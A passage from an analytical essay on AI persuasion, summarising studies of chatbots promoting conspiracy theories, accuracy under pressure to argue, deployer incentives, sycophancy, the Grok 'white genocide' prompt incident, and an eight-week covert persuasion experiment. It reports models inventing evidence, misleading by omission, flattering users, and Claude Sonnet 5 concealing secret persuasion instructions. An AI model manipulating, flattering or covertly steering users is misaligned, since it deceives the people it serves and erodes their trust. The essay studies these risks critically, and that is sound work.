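Telling GPT-4o to be accurate removed about two thirds of its power to promote the theories and hardly affected its power to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't argue for it, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. In the rest it did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of its usual effect. By those figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the loss, though Costello and colleagues attribute most of it to the conversations in which the model changed sides. The researchers recruited these participants separately, and they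 were about 11 years younger on average than those who talked to the standard model. But they responded to debunking about as strongly, so they probably weren't just harder to persuade.

Some of the effect survived because a model can mislead people with true statements. When the models were free to lie, even the most accurate quarter of their conversations raised belief in the theories by about 11 points. A model can mention every suspicious fact about an event and omit the ordinary explanation for each. Fact-checkers, who usually check one claim at a time, would find little to correct. Rand, an author of both conspiracy studies, made the same point about election chatbots in remarks reported by AIhub: "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

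GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theory, though it had the same permission to invent evidence as Claude, Gemini and Grok. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to support it, and openly declined in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So OpenAI had built a capable model that largely resisted this use when its competitors' leading models did not. All four models have since had successors, which may behave differently.

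Lying also seems to have helped the other models little. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, and Claude raised belief at least as much. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that persuaders don't need falsehoods.

### Accuracy when models pile up claims

Most deployers won't tell a model to lie, so its accuracy under ordinary instructions matters more. In the *Levers* experiments on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

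Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Newer and larger models weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

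Rand, who also worked on these experiments, offers an explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that needs enough facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones. This fits the figures for GPT-4o, which made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. If we take the counts as 25 and 10, the number of accurate claims rose from about 8 to between 15 and 16, so only about half of the 15 extra claims were accurate.

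The average conversation in the researchers' experiments contained about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one. They estimated that if a deployer combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, a conversation would contain about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones.

This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts, as a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain points out. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, once they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a reason for the models' success.

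Accuracy also depends on which side a model argues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the candidate on the right. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay factual.

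The gap varied widely. On a scale of 0 to 100, claims supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than claims supporting Kamala Harris. The gap was about six points in Poland and two or three in Canada. Lin and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two sides when the models argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The large American gap may therefore have more to do with those two candidates than with left and right in general.

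A model did the fact-checking, so its bias could have produced the same pattern. Lin and colleagues tested for this by having the model rate 207 news articles, and it agreed with professional fact-checkers slightly more than they agreed with one another. They also showed 80 of its verdicts from the American experiment to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average the group agreed with every verdict, though the average could hide disagreement between the parties. Twelve other models each wrote a single reply to 400 of the participants, and their replies showed a similar gap between the candidates.

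Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. If a model has fewer good facts for one candidate, it will run out of them sooner and, on Rand's explanation, start using worse ones. The unevenness could come from a fault in the model's training data, or the case for that candidate could rest less on checkable facts. But asking for facts doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Canada, models that Lin and colleagues told to avoid facts and evidence were about five points less accurate than models without that instruction.

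Listeners put little pressure on a persuader to be accurate. In the contest between AI and human experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so the inaccurate claims were probably persuading people too. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

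What people hear from other sources is often inaccurate too. Some of the models in that contest were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A referee who reviewed the election study for *Nature*, under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, thought readers might find its results mildly reassuring, given the low quality of cable news, social media posts and the political theories of friends and relatives.

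### Brandolini's law when refuting is cheap

Brandolini's law is the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the effort of producing it. Language models reduce the effort of both but may leave the ratio much as it was. Suppose a false claim takes 30 words and a refutation takes 200. At the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, the claim costs about a sixth of a cent and the refutation about one cent, or between eight and nine cents with a web search to check the facts. The checked refutation still costs about 50 times as much as the claim, a ratio similar to the nurse's, but almost anyone can afford nine cents.

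People read no faster than they used to. At 240 words a minute, the claim takes under eight seconds to read and the refutation takes 50. If the reader's time is worth £12 an hour, those 50 seconds are worth 17p (about 22 cents), roughly two and a half times what the refutation cost to produce.

Suppose the stranger and the nurse both use models, and the stranger's model posts 80 false claims in the parents' group. A parent with ten minutes can read all 80 claims, or about ten of them along with their refutations. The nurse's model could refute every claim for about $7, but the refutations would total 16,000 words and take over an hour to read. After the first few refutations, writing more helps very little. The nurse can do more by choosing the claims parents are most likely to believe and putting each refutation where people will see the claim.

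Refutations do work when people read them. In the first of Costello and colleagues' studies, everyone who had heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory then went through its false claims with a second model. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. In the second study, the participant whose confidence in the aircraft theory had risen to 99 ended at 10. But the researchers had told these people that the first model might have misled them, and had made the correction part of the study. The second model could also read the whole first conversation and the first model's instructions. Someone correcting falsehoods on a social network has none of these advantages.

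People may also be more reluctant to repeat a falsehood than to believe it. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against their theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Hearing the case for it had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the share willing to post in favour rose by less than nine points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing false content can hurt their reputation. If that caution carries over to real posts, it would help limit the spread of falsehoods without anyone having to read 16,000 words.

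### When a long answer is a full answer

A private conversation can also overwhelm a reader. In the fourth conspiracy study, the models made about 48 claims per conversation. The median conversation lasted 9.6 minutes, so a new claim arrived roughly every 12 seconds. Participants typed only about 120 words in total. Checking each claim for two minutes would have taken more than an hour and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information", unable to tell what matters most.

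A long answer can be the right one when there is a lot to answer. The stranger in the parents' group raised five claims, so a reply with two checkable facts about each would contain ten. But if a mother asked only whether she could sue the manufacturer and the chatbot added a dozen facts about measles deaths, she would have to read through them to find her answer, even if they were all true. One way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether deleting a claim from the reply leaves any of the other person's points unanswered. If it doesn't, the claim only made the case look bigger. A Gish gallop can consist entirely of such claims, even when all of them are true.

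A full answer can also arrive too fast for a person to challenge it. Good faith includes staying open to correction, and a person has little chance to correct a claim when the same message contains five others. In the expert contest, the unrestricted model made nearly six claims per reply, while the one limited to a debater's length and speed made about two. The slower model still tied with the coached debaters, so a deployer could give people time to object and keep most of the effect, losing about four points of persuasion.

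The chatbot in the parents' group could give one or two sentences on each of the five claims and offer the evidence for whichever one a parent asks about. This would save most parents several minutes, though it would cost slightly more if a parent asked about all five, because the model would reread the conversation each time.

### Arguing an assigned side

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decided which side the model would argue, as a campaign using the model would.

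Taking an assigned side doesn't seem to make a model's arguments worse. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models the same moral and political questions repeatedly, in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated those questions before another model acting as judge, and won more often when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. But when a different model compared each debater's arguments for both sides, it rated the ones against the debater's earlier answer as better, especially for clarity and relevance.

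The judge may have shared the debaters' views, since models learn from similar text. That would help the side they favoured win, whichever debater argued for it. No human judged these debates, so the study is weak evidence about what persuades people.

Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. The models tended to choose the judge's side. When a chatbot comes to agree with a user, the user may think it has honestly conceded, but it may only be adapting to its audience, as models sometimes do when a user keeps objecting.

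To concede a point honestly, a model has to recognise when its opponent is right. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, doubt that models can. They collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and an OpenAI model, and had five professional annotators and four other models assess the arguments and pick a winner. The judging models' assessments often matched the annotators' little better than chance. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw, while the judging models almost never did and usually favoured the second speaker. The model that debated under formal rules still persuaded 11% of its human opponents to change their minds. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that an agent can argue convincingly without knowing what it is talking about.

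That conclusion is stronger than the researchers' evidence. They deliberately used different models for judging and for debating, so they didn't test whether any model understood the debates it had won. The annotators agreed closely about the arguments but not about who won, which suggests that picking a winner was partly a matter of taste. GPT-4o, the best judge, agreed moderately well with the annotators about whether reasons were relevant and consistent. All the models are now old, but the early trials are still relevant here. In those trials, the model with formal rules challenged its opponents' statements point by point and conceded too little, so the researchers limited its questions and added rules for conceding. Deployers who want a model to concede points may likewise have to instruct it to do so.

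An advocate with an assigned side can meet most of the standards for good faith. It can use accurate evidence, answer what the other person said, and concede points, as a barrister does when she accepts that a witness was mistaken but still asks for an acquittal. Staying open to correction is harder, because a good enough correction should change the advocate's conclusion, and the assignment rules that out. This may seldom matter on questions of values, such as how many immigrants a country should admit, since few corrections would settle them, but it can matter a great deal on questions of fact. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate evidence, it sometimes had to choose between the evidence and its assigned side, and it chose the evidence. GPT-5.2 did so most of the time even without being told to use only accurate evidence. A health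 service that wanted to inform parents accurately about measles could accept a chatbot that behaved this way, but a campaign probably wouldn't pay for one that might recommend the other candidate.

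## What the deployer pays for and decides

Suppose a mother in the parents' group copies the stranger's five claims into a chatbot and asks which are true. She may get two sentences and advice to see a doctor, or a page of evidence that includes what the stranger got right. Much of the difference comes from the budget and instructions the deployer set beforehand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deploy their own models in consumer chatbots, and their help pages describe in some detail how they limit usage.

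### The budget for an answer

A user without a subscription gets a smaller model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, free users and subscribers to the low-priced Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, while other paying customers began getting GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. At list prices, thirty six-turn conversations a month cost about 6 cents with Luna and more than $5 with OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has a billion weekly users. If each of them had thirty such conversations a month, the computing would cost about $60 million a month with Luna and $5 billion with Astra.

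The smaller model may be nearly as accurate. OpenAI tested an earlier pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, on financial, medical and legal questions that called for factual detail. Luna gave 62% fewer answers containing an error than the previous default model, and Sol gave 68% fewer, so people who pay nothing got most of the improvement. OpenAI gives no such figures for long arguments, in which models tend to get worse.

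The deployer also pays for hidden reasoning, which can help a model answer the stranger's fourth claim, that most people in a recent outbreak had been vaccinated. Suppose measles reaches 1,000 children, of whom 980 have had the vaccine. If 3% of the vaccinated children and 90% of the others catch it, there will be about 29 vaccinated cases and 18 unvaccinated ones. The stranger would be right about the outbreak, even though the vaccine had cut each child's risk thirtyfold. A model that works through this arithmetic before answering can concede the claim and explain why it is no argument against the vaccine, whereas one that answers at once may well deny it.

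Anthropic describes a user's allowance as a "conversation budget". How fast it runs out depends on the model, the length of the conversation, the tools in use and the effort level, which affects how many tokens the model uses for an answer. Anthropic advises users who are running low to reduce the effort level for routine tasks and to ask Claude not to search the web when they don't need current information. The advice is sensible, but users can't always tell when it applies. A model can probably answer the claim about measles before 1963 from memory, but it would have to look up a recent outbreak.

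The most powerful settings have the tightest limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists 15 messages a month to Pro models for a standard seat, enough for two and a half six-turn conversations, and 50 a week for a premium seat. In May 2026, Google switched Gemini to limits based on how much computing each user consumes. Subscribers get 2, 4, 20 or 80 times the free allowance, depending on the plan, and extended reasoning uses up the allowance faster.

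Deployers also influence how long the replies are. OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's answers in August 2026. Its example was a cyclist in San Francisco asking whether it will rain on the way to the beach. The old model answered in about 170 words and the new one in about 70, which would save about half a cent at Astra's prices. The new answer is easier to use, but it leaves out a warning about high surf and rip currents that the old one had included in case the cyclist stayed on the beach. A swimmer might need that warning, though most cyclists wouldn't. A campaign has less reason to shorten replies, since holding a model to a debater's length and speed made it 4.2 points less persuasive.

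Message limits for ordinary chat have loosened. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, free users had a limited allowance every five hours, and subscribers on two of the cheaper plans dropped to a smaller model after 160 messages in three hours. By December, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* promised free users unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse. The mother can therefore keep asking about measles for as long as she likes, but only with the small model.

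The model can also change in the middle of an argument. In April 2026, Google let people who had used up their allowance of Gemini's better models continue the same chat with a faster, simpler one. Someone going through the five claims in order could have discussed the first three with one model and the rest with a weaker one.

A model can also process only so much text at once, which causes problems in very long conversations. As a chat with Claude nears that limit, Anthropic may have the model summarise the earlier messages, which uses up more of the allowance. OpenAI offers to start a new chat with a summary and warns that this may lose an earlier instruction or the user's exact wording. A model working from a summary may therefore be unable to answer what the user actually said.

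Subscribers can't be sure how much argument their fee will buy next month. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reports that OpenAI corrected a billing mistake in November, and that paying users could then reach their GPT-6.2 limits up to 40% faster. In the worst case, an allowance that had covered 100 tasks would cover about 71.

### What the instructions change

Adding a 25-token sentence to the system prompt raises the cost of a six-turn conversation with Astra by about a tenth of a cent, but it can change the whole answer. If the deployer tells the model to correct mistakes even when users seem attached to them, the mother gets an explanation of all five claims. If the deployer tells it to avoid medical subjects, she gets a polite refusal and still has only the stranger's version. Refusing costs little, and after the Air Canada case a company may also think it safer.

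An instruction about accuracy also sharply reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories. A deployer can also tell a model to take a side without telling users. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Its instructions were to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. The researchers found that arguments for the policy were easier to fit in than arguments against it. The arguments against also tended to begin by acknowledging the policy's benefits, while those in favour often mentioned no drawbacks. So two deployers could give a model the same instruction for opposite sides and get arguments of unequal strength.

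The best-known case of a political instruction in a real product involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to people on X, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

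xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It was the company's second such explanation that year, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It did promise to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reported.

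Outsiders have only xAI's word for the cause, but the explanation is plausible because the behaviour started suddenly and lasted a few hours. People noticed it because the replies were so far off the subject. If the new instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, the people asking might have taken the claim for ordinary information. Publishing the prompts would help to catch that kind of change if the published version is the one in use, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training.

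### What each payer gains

A deployer's instructions depend on what it wants from the conversation. All the payers in the table have some reason to be honest, but most also have a competing reason to flatter or pressure the user.

| Who pays | If the model corrects the user | If it flatters the user | If it persuades the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | The company keeps customers who value being right and may lose those who don't | Renewals, until a customer notices | Usually nothing |
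| Advertisers | Trust in the assistant, but perhaps a lost sale | More time spent where ads appear | A sale, if the subject is a product |
| Campaign | Something only when the truth helps its candidate | Goodwill | A vote |
| Charity | Trust, and perhaps a smaller gift | A gift today | A gift, or a regular donor |
| Public-health service | Better decisions | Little | Vaccinations, usually a benefit to the user |

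Subscriptions give a company mixed incentives about long arguments. At list prices, a fee of $20 a month covers about 116 six-turn conversations with Astra, or nearly four a day. Beyond that, the company would lose money on each conversation, so its most profitable customers renew every month and write rarely. The company has no reason to prolong an argument about measles, but it has a good reason to leave the mother satisfied with the answer, because it wants her to renew.

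Advertising reverses part of this, because each further conversation is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with adult users of ChatGPT's free and Go plans in the United States. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand and promised that ChatGPT's answers would stay "independent and unbiased". By December, free users in some countries could expect to see ads. Early in the year, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go users*, Anthropic advertised its refusal to carry ads, while Google showed them in the AI answers on its search pages but had no plans for them in Gemini.

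If a deployer shows one ad in each six-turn conversation, it needs to earn about $2 per thousand ads to cover the cost of GPT-6 Luna, and about $170 to cover Astra. Ads can therefore pay for a small model much more easily than for the strongest one. OpenAI can keep its promise and still have a reason to please people, since someone who closes the app after an unwelcome correction sees no more ads.

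A charity that wants people to give again has more to lose from exaggerating than a campaign that just wants votes. If the charity's chatbot lets a donor believe that £10 will feed a family for a month when it will feed them for a week, the donor may give the £10 and then never give again. But the exaggeration will only hurt the charity if the donor finds out, and few donors ever see what their money bought.

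The public-health service's interests come closest to the user's, though much depends on how its managers measure success. Doctors advise against the measles vaccine for people with a severely weakened immune system. The service has a slight incentive to leave that out if its managers count vaccinations, but a strong incentive to mention it if they count illnesses among all its patients, including those the vaccine could harm.

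For an everyday assistant, persuading people can be bad for business. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose assistant secretly argued with them found it more biased than a control group found theirs. They were also less willing to keep using it (by 0.14 points on a five-point scale) and to recommend it (by 0.13). The number of messages they sent during the experiment didn't measurably fall, but the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week. These differences are small, but a company with a billion users might still notice them, and it would be risking them for a tiny change in opinion.

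### Why agreeing may pay better than arguing

Developers learn from their users' reactions. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists "real-world feedback" among the things the company gains as more people use its products. When it released GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026, OpenAI said the tone and flow of the model's conversations directly reflected user feedback. Such feedback is a good way to find out whether a chatbot is pleasant or confusing, but a poor way to find out whether it was right to disagree, because the person rating the chatbot is the one it disagreed with.

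In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become far too flattering. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which it thought had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests with a small number of users, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt something was slightly off.

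A study published later that year suggests why users' ratings can mislead a developer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A deployer hoping for renewals would welcome that willingness, even though it doesn't guarantee that users will pay.

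Velez and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from 2026. They took 437 opening messages from conversations in which their assistant had slipped in an argument, and had a model write openly persuasive replies. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored these 0.41 standard deviations lower than the original replies. A developer who trained a chatbot on such scores would probably make it argue less. The open arguments may have scored lower more for changing the subject than for disagreeing, though, since few people who ask about their household budget want a debate about basic income.

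Whether flattery keeps more customers than correction depends on how many of them later discover they were wrong. Suppose 1,000 subscribers are each wrong about something. If the assistant corrects them, 30 are annoyed enough to cancel. If it agrees with them, nobody cancels at first, but half of those who later discover the mistake do. Agreeing loses fewer customers only if fewer than 60 of the 1,000, or 6%, ever find out. Someone whose computer program doesn't run finds out within a minute, but someone who is wrong about a quarrel with a sister, or about what caused a nephew's autism, may never find out. On this reasoning, companies that depend on renewals would be most willing to correct subscribers about things subscribers can check, and most tempted to agree with them about politics, family and themselves.

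OpenAI's later changes fit that pattern only partly. The update of August 2026 targeted mistakes that people tend to discover, such as wrong dates, numbers and rules. But OpenAI also described the new model as correcting people "when simply agreeing wouldn’t be useful", without limiting this to facts they could check. Bad publicity may be one reason. In 2025 users posted GPT-4o's most absurd compliments on social media, so OpenAI's reputation suffered even from flattery that had pleased the person who got it.

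### The developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that limit what a deployer can have their models do. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, forbade the models to steer users toward an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. When a question had several sides, the models were by default to describe the important ones fairly. They could write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but could not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their views. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies went further and barred customers from using its services for political campaigning or lobbying.

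Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. By default, it should give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its own opinions on them to itself, but state plainly what the evidence has settled. Deployers may change some of these defaults, for example to give students a one-sided opponent to debate, but they may not have Claude manipulate users against the users' own interests.

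Under either set of rules, a model should tell the mother that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. If she asks whether the state should make vaccination compulsory, the model should set out the arguments on both sides. The rules are harder to apply to questions that mix facts with values, such as how much the state should compensate the few people whom vaccines injure.

Models don't always follow these rules. Velez and colleagues ran their secretly persuasive assistant partly on Claude Sonnet 5, which followed an instruction to conceal what it was doing. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues let it invent evidence. A document of this kind makes the developer's intentions public, so researchers and users can check the model's behaviour against them.

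### Power over what a model will argue

Hackenburg and colleagues share the common worry that rich organisations will have better persuasive models than everyone else. They also describe how, even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could favour one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, which would give power to the suppliers of persuasion rather than its users.

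In a hypothetical referendum on basic income, each campaign has $17,000, enough for 100,000 conversations with the same model at 17 cents each. The model argues for the Yes campaign as well as the AI in the expert contest did and moves people by 13 points, but it gives the No campaign a balanced summary that moves nobody. The No campaign can't fix this by spending more on that model.

But the campaign can use another supplier. If another company's model, or an open one that anyone may run, would argue for No and move people by 9 points, the campaign loses only 4 of the 13 points when the first supplier refuses. How much a refusal weakens the campaign therefore depends on how much better the supplier's model is than the best other model that will argue the same side. A refusal matters most when one company is far ahead, or when all the leading companies refuse the same things. Their refusals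 clearly differed in early 2026, when GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories and its competitors didn't.

Basic income is a realistic example because AI developers may care about the result, which is partly why Velez and colleagues chose it. A nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied basic income as a possible response to unemployment caused by AI. This isn't evidence that OpenAI has slanted its models, but it would give voters reason to want someone outside the company to check. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and look for answers that have become more political. Auditors could also ask for the best case on each side and compare the two, which would reveal a model that argues well for Yes but poorly for No.

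Few people would object to a supplier using the same power to stop its model from telling parents that the measles vaccine causes autism. Hackenburg and colleagues expect accuracy to depend mostly on those who build and deploy the models, because listeners are so poor at spotting inaccurate claims. But a company that can block false claims can block unwelcome ones in the same way, and users see only that the model declined.

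A supplier can't avoid the problem by refusing all campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. If models argued for no one, a party that can pay canvassers £140 an hour would keep doing so, while a residents' group with $200 would lose the only advocacy it could afford.

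## How much assistants persuade in everyday use

In most persuasion experiments, including the contest with human experts, researchers pay people to discuss a set subject. Most people who use everyday assistants want help with something else, such as a letter or a spreadsheet. A company that hoped to change their politics would have to use stealth persuasion, slipping arguments for a position into conversations about other things without saying so. Velez and colleagues spent eight weeks comparing this with overt persuasion, in which a model openly argues for a position on a set topic.

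Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for an assistant the researchers had built. It could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, much like ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5, and people could import their preferences from an assistant they already used. For four weeks, participants got used to it while doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

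In early August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. The 1,422 people in the stealth group got an assistant that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income. It argued against the policy with 903 of them and for it with 519. A control group of 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. The other 632 also kept it, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one overt conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view.

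Velez and colleagues wanted their assistant to be less obvious than Grok had been about South Africa. They instructed it to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences about basic income "as a natural continuation, not a lecture." Someone weighing two job offers, for example, might read that a basic income would make it easier to turn down a bad one. A second model checked each insertion, and if it flagged a closing paragraph as forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

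Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes toward the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. If one of the study's questions, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, had been a ballot proposal, stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

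The 95% interval for the stealth effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36. Seven weekly surveys during the study, which used only one of the three questions on basic income, found no detectable effect and no clear sign of growth.

### Why stealth persuasion did so little

Part of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. The stealth group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them, or roughly twice per person in eight weeks.

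Most political subjects would have come up less often than basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because it is relevant to so much of what people ask about. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on their platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had encountered basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought the share to 60% by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

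Some mentions also hedged or failed to argue the assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of at least one conversation that did argue it by 51 percentage points. This makes it possible to estimate the effect on the people the assistant actually reached. If those who never met an argument didn't change, the whole average effect must have come from the 51% who did:

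0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The researchers' unrounded figures give 0.068. If the only problem were that arguments were rare, people who met one would have moved about as far as people in the overt conversation, who moved by 0.36. The average across the whole group would then have been about 0.18, more than five times what the researchers found. Failing to reach people therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap and leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

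Length probably explains some of the difference. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. Elite debaters in the expert contest also averaged 54 words, but in a single reply, while the stealth assistant had only one chance per conversation. Someone who has asked about job offers is also unlikely to object to an aside about basic income, so the assistant seldom had an objection to answer.

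Forgetting probably explains some more of the difference. The overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, while people in the stealth group might have read their 54 words weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues looked separately at the 24% of respondents who had given the assistant a natural opening in the last 24 hours. Among them the stealth effect was 0.099, or 0.14 for those the assistant reached, about two fifths of the overt effect. With a seven-day window, the effect was 0.059. People who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, so this evidence is only suggestive.

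The models were able to persuade people in a separate trial with 1,000 paid participants, where one conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

The effects on supporters and opponents of basic income also suggest that getting the argument into the conversation mattered. The overt conversation had a larger effect on supporters (0.42) than on opponents (0.22), but stealth persuasion had a smaller effect on supporters (0.022) than on opponents (0.057). Arguments against the policy were harder to fit in, so supporters heard fewer of them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference between the two stealth figures is small.

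It is less clear whether more mentions would have persuaded people more. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded. They interpret this as evidence that the message was weak even when people received it. But the stealth group as a whole had about 1.2 persuasive conversations each and moved by 0.034. At that rate, the top third's 1.1 extra conversations would add only about 0.03, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. Mentions could still add up over a year or two.

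### What it would cost the provider

People in the stealth group rated their assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher for bias. The overt chatbot scored 1.55 and 1.28 higher on the same measures than a chatbot that discussed something apolitical. Stealth persuasion therefore had about a tenth of the effect of overt persuasion and aroused about a tenth of the suspicion.

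Participants in the treatment group were less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it, but they trusted it as much as the control group did. Suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned some participants that a chatbot was biased against their party before it tried to correct a misconception. The stronger of two warnings reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. A company whose secret instruction became public might therefore lose some of its influence on every other subject too.

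Velez and colleagues' reward model, which scored stealth replies above overt replies to the same messages, gives an idea of what users dislike. All the stealth replies mentioned basic income, but only 58% of the overt ones did. When both mentioned it, the overt reply scored 0.76 standard deviations lower, but when only the stealth reply did, the scores were about the same. By this measure, a provider loses almost no user approval when its assistant makes a passing remark, but a good deal when it argues at length. However, scores for single replies don't measure how eight weeks of passing remarks affect a user's opinion of the assistant, and in the experiment that opinion fell.

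### Why the real effect could be smaller or larger

Several features of the experiment probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would be for a real company. The researchers paid participants $4 a week for regular use and steered them toward economic subjects. Few politicians have said much about basic income, so many people hold their opinions of it loosely. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on abortion or in a presidential race.

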